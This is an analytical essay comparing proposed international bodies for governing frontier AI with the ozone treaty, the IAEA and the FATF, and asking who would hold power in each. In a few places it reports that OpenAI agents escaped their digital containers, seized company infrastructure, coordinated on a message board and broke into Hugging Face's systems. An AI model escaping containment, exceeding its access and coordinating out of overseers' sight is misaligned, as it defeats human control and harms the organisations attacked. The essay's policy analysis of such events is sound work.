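One explanation for the ozone treaty's success is that the problem was easy. A few large companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes turned out to be affordable, and people could understand the threat of skin cancer. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites American government estimates from the 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring Americans $3,575 billion in benefits if other countries joined the treaty, or $1,373 billion if the United States acted alone. By these estimates, acting alone would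 bring benefits worth 65 times the cost, so the United States had no reason to wait for others. By contrast, Sunstein cites an estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion for a benefit of $12 billion.

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler went further in 1997, raising the selection problem again. They argued that the pattern of cuts in the late 1980s looked like what countries would have chosen separately, and that the treaty was therefore at first mostly a record of what they were already prepared to do.

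That argument covers only the early years. It does not explain why countries with less to gain later gave up the chemicals completely, or why companies did not move production to those countries. The trade limits and the fund for poorer countries explain both better. The limits also gave companies a reason to develop substitutes.

Comparing the ozone treaty with the climate treaties cannot show how much their design contributed to their results. The two problems differ in the number of producers, the cost of alternatives and how clearly people saw the harm, while the treaties differ in their voting rules, trade limits and funding. With only two cases, any of these six differences could explain the results. Adding nuclear weapons and technical standards brings in more differences but only two more cases. The cases are also not independent, because climate negotiators deliberately copied parts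 of the ozone treaty.

Comparisons within the ozone treaty are more useful, because the members and most of the rules stay the same. The exemptions for methyl bromide, which was harder to replace than CFCs for some crops, suggest that the cost of substitutes mattered even with good rules. But the rules and the fund probably did help to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, though it is early and chemical companies again had replacements to sell. Hydrofluorocarbons cause the same slow warming that the climate talks have struggled with, yet world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all parties met their first targets.

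No government has yet tried the ozone treaty's rules on a problem where the alternatives are expensive and the leading producer stays outside the agreement, so we can't tell from past experience whether they would work there.

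## What international bodies are proposed for AI, and who would hold power in them?

The United States, the leading producer of frontier AI, opposes the international bodies that others have proposed for governing it. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that would set standards for the most capable models. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI in a speech at the United Nations, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).

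### An agency to set standards and enable verification

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" became prominent in May 2023, when Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI published the post *Governance of superintelligence*. They expected that projects above a certain level of capability or computing power would eventually need an international authority to inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers release models. A month later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create it.

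The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that by early 2024 the search for a single institution had faded, and many people expected several overlapping bodies. That year, a UN advisory group considered an AI agency but did not recommend one, although it thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious. Its proposals led to the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, took up the idea again. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories, according to The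 Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* reports that nine more countries signed soon afterwards.

The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want the UN's members to consider founding an institution that would write standards, "enable verification" and call a meeting of governments whenever a model's abilities passed an agreed threshold.

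Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews, but it could be much weaker than the IAEA or OpenAI's 2023 proposal, because it could "enable" verification just by approving test methods or auditors, without inspecting anything itself. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes a body that would set binding standards and carry out checks, which goes further than what the leaders signed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the call is not binding and defines no thresholds.

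The call also doesn't specify how governments would vote. A board that reserved seats for the most technologically advanced states, as the IAEA's does, would include the United States and China. An assembly with one vote per country would give most of the votes to countries with no frontier developer.

Under either rule, the institution would depend on developers to tell it that a model had crossed a threshold. For example, one threshold might cover models that can break into a power grid's control system without human help. The developer's own tests would probably reveal this ability first, so governments could meet in time only if the developer told someone. Even then, the call would give them no power to stop the model's release.

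Leaders from 31 countries discussed next steps online on 28 October. Experts from interested governments will look at possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested starting with a pilot programme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, as aviation does.

In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional breach of the rules can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. AI developers would probably need a similar assurance before they voluntarily reported embarrassing failures.

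On 9 November a smaller group agreed on the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and counts ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* counts seven companies. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when necessary. The French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. Companies signed alongside governments, so each could decide whether to accept the text. Google and Meta did not sign.

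Supporters of the Finnish and Norwegian call could put more pressure on companies through trade. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa join the EU in requiring safety tests and independent audits for access to their markets. India and Japan would add two very large markets, but neither had signed the call at its launch.

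### Grading governments instead of inspecting companies

Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December a body that would judge governments and would not send inspectors into companies. He saw little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development, but he thought the danger was urgent. By his account, about 1,200 OpenAI agents had escaped their digital containers, taken over part of the company's infrastructure and used a message board to plan the attack on Hugging Face.

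Trager proposes a body that governments could create through a declaration at a summit, without a treaty. He thinks this would take only months. Its members would agree on safety standards and write them into their own laws. The standards might require outside evaluation of models and strict supervision of AI that develops the next generation of AI. The body would certify the countries that met its standards and name those that did not. Members would be expected to trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards.

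Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards. Assessors examine each country's laws and how well they work. A country with serious weaknesses may go on a "grey list", and the worst cases go on a "black list", which in 2025 contained Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. FATF members must apply extra scrutiny to transactions with blacklisted countries.

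Banks often go further than the rules require. A bank that earns $2 million a year from customers in a listed country might see a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion fine for mishandling one of them. The expected fine would be $10 million a year, five times the income, so the bank would have a good reason to leave even if no government told it to. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that countries on the FATF's lists adopted the laws it wanted against terrorist financing faster than other countries did.

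A chipmaker has less reason to avoid a listed country, because it would give up a profitable sale and would risk a penalty for selling only if its own government had banned the sale. The body Trager proposes would therefore depend on governments to restrict exports. He suggests that the Netherlands could withhold chip-printing machines, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory systems, and Japan and Taiwan materials for making chips.

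An AI version of the FATF, like Chips for Peace, would be difficult without the United States. Banks fear the FATF's lists largely because they need access to dollars, which gives the American government much of the power behind the lists. The AI version might have to begin without the United States and perhaps put pressure on it. Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

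The FATF's record suggests that a body of this kind would hesitate to list the United States. In 2016 the FATF rated the country non-compliant with its standard on identifying the real owners of companies, but it has never listed it. Türkiye and South Africa, also members, have both been on the grey list. The comparison is not exact, because the FATF considers a country's whole record, but governments would probably find it harder to penalise the country that supplies their chips than a smaller one.

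Trager argues that compliance would be easy to check because laws are public. For example, the body could read American laws and executive orders to see whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. But reading a law does not show whether anyone enforces it. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its standards, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to act on them effectively.

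Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) warns that money launderers can exploit this uneven enforcement and could use AI to find the weakest jurisdictions. An AI developer could similarly move a training run to a country with strict laws but few inspectors to enforce them. Trager would partly address this problem with data from companies that supply computing power and agreements for leading developers to share information directly.

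The FATF's members decide by consensus, but most of the places that apply its standards are not members. If an AI body worked the same way, its founders would write rules for many countries that had no vote. Poorer countries might also suffer much of the harm from being listed. When banks avoid a country because of the FATF, they can make it harder for charities to work there and for migrants to send money home.

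### A ban on superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He defines superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. He argues that slowing development would do nothing to remove the threat of extinction. His proposal would allow other AI development to continue, including for defence.

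Under Miotti's plan, strong countries would ban superintelligence at home and seek bilateral agreements with others. They would back these agreements with "credible deterrence" and use the West's control over advanced chips to stop anyone else from building it. He does not want a global regulator. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence and require the government to champion an international agreement. More than 70 British parliamentarians have urged the prime minister to adopt it. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation.

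A ban on "AI that no human can control" needs a test that works before anyone has built such a system, and that phrase does not provide one. Lawmakers would have to choose earlier warning signs, such as the amount of computation used in training or the ability to improve other AI systems without human help. Whoever chose the signs would decide how much ordinary AI research the ban covered.

Miotti also expects control over chips to verify the agreements. The threat of losing chips might stop a country from cheating, but to detect cheating, inspectors would still need a way to check how developers use the chips. His term "credible deterrence" is also vague. If it includes military force, the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites suggest that an attack could leave inspectors knowing less than before.

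The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that also wants to stop superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that gives China a larger role. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research, tracks AI chips and verifies how they are used. China would be more likely to accept this than a Western coalition's control over its chips, but both countries would have to want the treaty, and they have the most to gain from frontier AI.

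Other campaigners want a pause with conditions for ending it. Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, supports a coalition that wants development to stop until there is strong public support for it and scientific consensus that it can proceed safely. He does not name a body that would decide when both conditions have been met. If governments decided by consensus, any one of them could prolong the pause, but if each decided for itself, the first country that wanted to resume could do so.

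A common objection is that no country will stop unless it knows its rivals have stopped too. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and whether Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead.

This objection is much weaker against preparing for a slowdown, because nobody has to stop anything while engineers develop ways to verify one. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support this work internationally. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026).

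### National control and talks with Beijing

The Trump administration wants to keep decisions about AI at the national level. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes an American approach based on executive power and company blueprints. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The regulator could block a release and impose fines based on revenue. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers.

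An American regulator with Amodei's proposed powers could control more of frontier AI development than most international bodies, because so many of the leading developers are American. But people elsewhere would have no say in how much risk it accepted on their behalf. The White House Accord gives no public authority the power to block a model.

The administration has still been willing to talk to China. On 20 September, American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, The Jakarta Post reported. The two governments agreed that month on a dialogue and an incident channel. They had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

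In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping the dialogue between the two countries technical. Experts would compare how they test models and how they reduce risks such as cyberattacks and AI assistance with biological weapons. Neither country would have to make binding commitments, and disputes over chip exports would stay out of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks could later grow into a network of officials from more countries.

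Talks of this kind require little from either government, so they can start quickly. Each side could learn from the other's evidence without gaining any control over the other's developers.

An incident channel also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government can also pass on only what it knows, so the American government could not warn China about escaped AI agents if their developer had not told it. Requiring developers to report incidents to their own governments would therefore make the channel much more useful.

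### China's proposals and the UN

China presents itself as a supporter of global AI governance and of access to AI for poorer countries. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) lists a governance initiative from 2023, a plan from 2024 to help countries develop AI, and a global action plan from 2025. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host in Shanghai.

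Wong and Fedasiuk write from the viewpoint of American interests. They concede that China's efforts may have been more for show than substance so far, but expect them to win goodwill in developing countries and help spread Chinese standards. They want the United States to take part in international talks to influence the rules. They argue that American companies could otherwise face higher costs and more friction abroad.

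Many governments have good reason to welcome China's offer of skills training, computing power and models that anyone may download. Countries without frontier developers have little control over how companies train the most powerful models, but they can use this kind of help. It was also governments' first priority at the UN Dialogue. China can provide it without letting outsiders inspect its own developers.

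If China paid for most of the new organisation's work, the budget would matter more than the voting rules, because countries that received free training would hesitate to criticise China. Giving donors and recipients equal seats, as the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund does, would reduce this problem.

A UN-centred approach can be independent of China's plans. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Palacio (2026) calls for an arrangement that no bloc could treat as its own project. Leading AI countries, middle powers and developing economies would all have a voice, and universities, companies and civil society would take part. Having a voice would not guarantee them a vote, however, and if the body copied the consensus rule of the climate talks, one country could block a text that the others supported.

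The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* suggests that national AI institutes form a network, without central control, to test systems and develop common methods. This would help countries produce their own evidence. But an institute that finds a dangerous model would still need a government or a company to act on the result.

### Who would hold each power?

| Proposal | Deciding | Supplying evidence | Writing rules | Checking compliance | Granting or withholding benefits |
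|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency in the Finnish and Norwegian call | UN member states, by a rule not yet chosen | Developers and independent evaluators | The institution and governments | Evaluators, with an undefined role for the institution | Governments could share expertise, but the call names no penalty |
| Trager's standards body | Member governments | Developers, suppliers of computing power and public laws | Member governments | The body judges states, and states supervise companies | Members can refuse to trade |
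| Miotti's ban | A coalition of strong states | Not specified | National parliaments and pairs of governments | Coalition members, by means not specified | Western governments that control chips |
| US policy and talks with China | Each government separately | Mainly developers | Each government, with advice from companies | National regulators or auditors | Each government |
| China's UN-centred approach | UN member states, with more influence for donors | Scientists and governments | UN and standards bodies | National governments | Countries and companies that offer models, training and computing power |

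Governments would make the decisions in every row of the table, which has no column for civil society. But governments would often depend on developers to tell them what a model can do. Under the Finnish and Norwegian call, independent evaluators could reduce that dependence if a law guaranteed their access.

### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

Hatz's review of 43 works on AI and nuclear governance includes three objections to comparing the two: AI is digital, private companies lead its development whereas governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes, and there is no agreed view of how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that comparisons can be useful for their differences as well as their similarities.

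Private ownership does not prevent international inspection. The IAEA inspects privately owned reactors in Japan because the Japanese government has accepted safeguards on the country's nuclear material and requires companies by law to cooperate. Governments would need similar laws requiring AI developers to keep records and admit inspectors, and many of these laws would be new.

The lack of agreement about the danger is a more serious problem. Even in Norway, whose prime minister helped launch the call, AI researchers disagree about the risks and the pace of development, Anews reported. But governments do not always need to agree fully on a danger before they act. They signed the Montreal Protocol before the NASA panel had reported its findings. And in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union rejected each other's plans for controlling the atomic bomb, even though both knew what it could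 do.

Governments agreed on what they were trying to prevent in the ozone case, but with AI some worry most about losing control of the systems, and others about cyberattacks or unequal access. An agency that tried to address all of these concerns would need a compromise among those governments. A system for reporting serious incidents would need much less compromise, because governments that disagree about the risk of extinction can still want to know about a break-in.

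### Could governments enforce existing laws instead?

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that an international agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In his view, governments are losing control of the companies rather than the technology. He told cash.ch that the EU and the United States could already act against leading developers by enforcing European law and laws against hacking. He said the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, would soon end their irresponsible behaviour.

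Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He also wants national governments to act now, but thinks they need new powers. He calls for licences before development and release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause serious harm, and a halt to the most dangerous work, including work on AI that improves itself.

Spielkamp is right that a new agency could take years. The IAEA began work three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. The FATF published its first standards less than a year after the 1989 summit, which supports Trager's case for starting without a treaty. Neither timetable justifies leaving existing laws unused during negotiations.

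Existing laws may be weaker than Spielkamp suggests, though. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A single fine could therefore reach €1 billion only for a company with revenue above about €33 billion. The Act does not provide for prison sentences.

The main American hacking law mostly covers people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. If an AI agent broke into a computer without instructions, prosecutors might struggle to show that anyone at the company had the required intent. A civil claim for negligence could be easier to prove, but it would usually come after the damage.

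Tougher punishment could also make Wong's reporting system harder to run, because executives who might go to prison would have a reason to hide near misses. The aviation system suggests that governments could combine the two by protecting developers that promptly report near misses while still prosecuting crimes or failures that cause serious harm, including those a developer tried to conceal.
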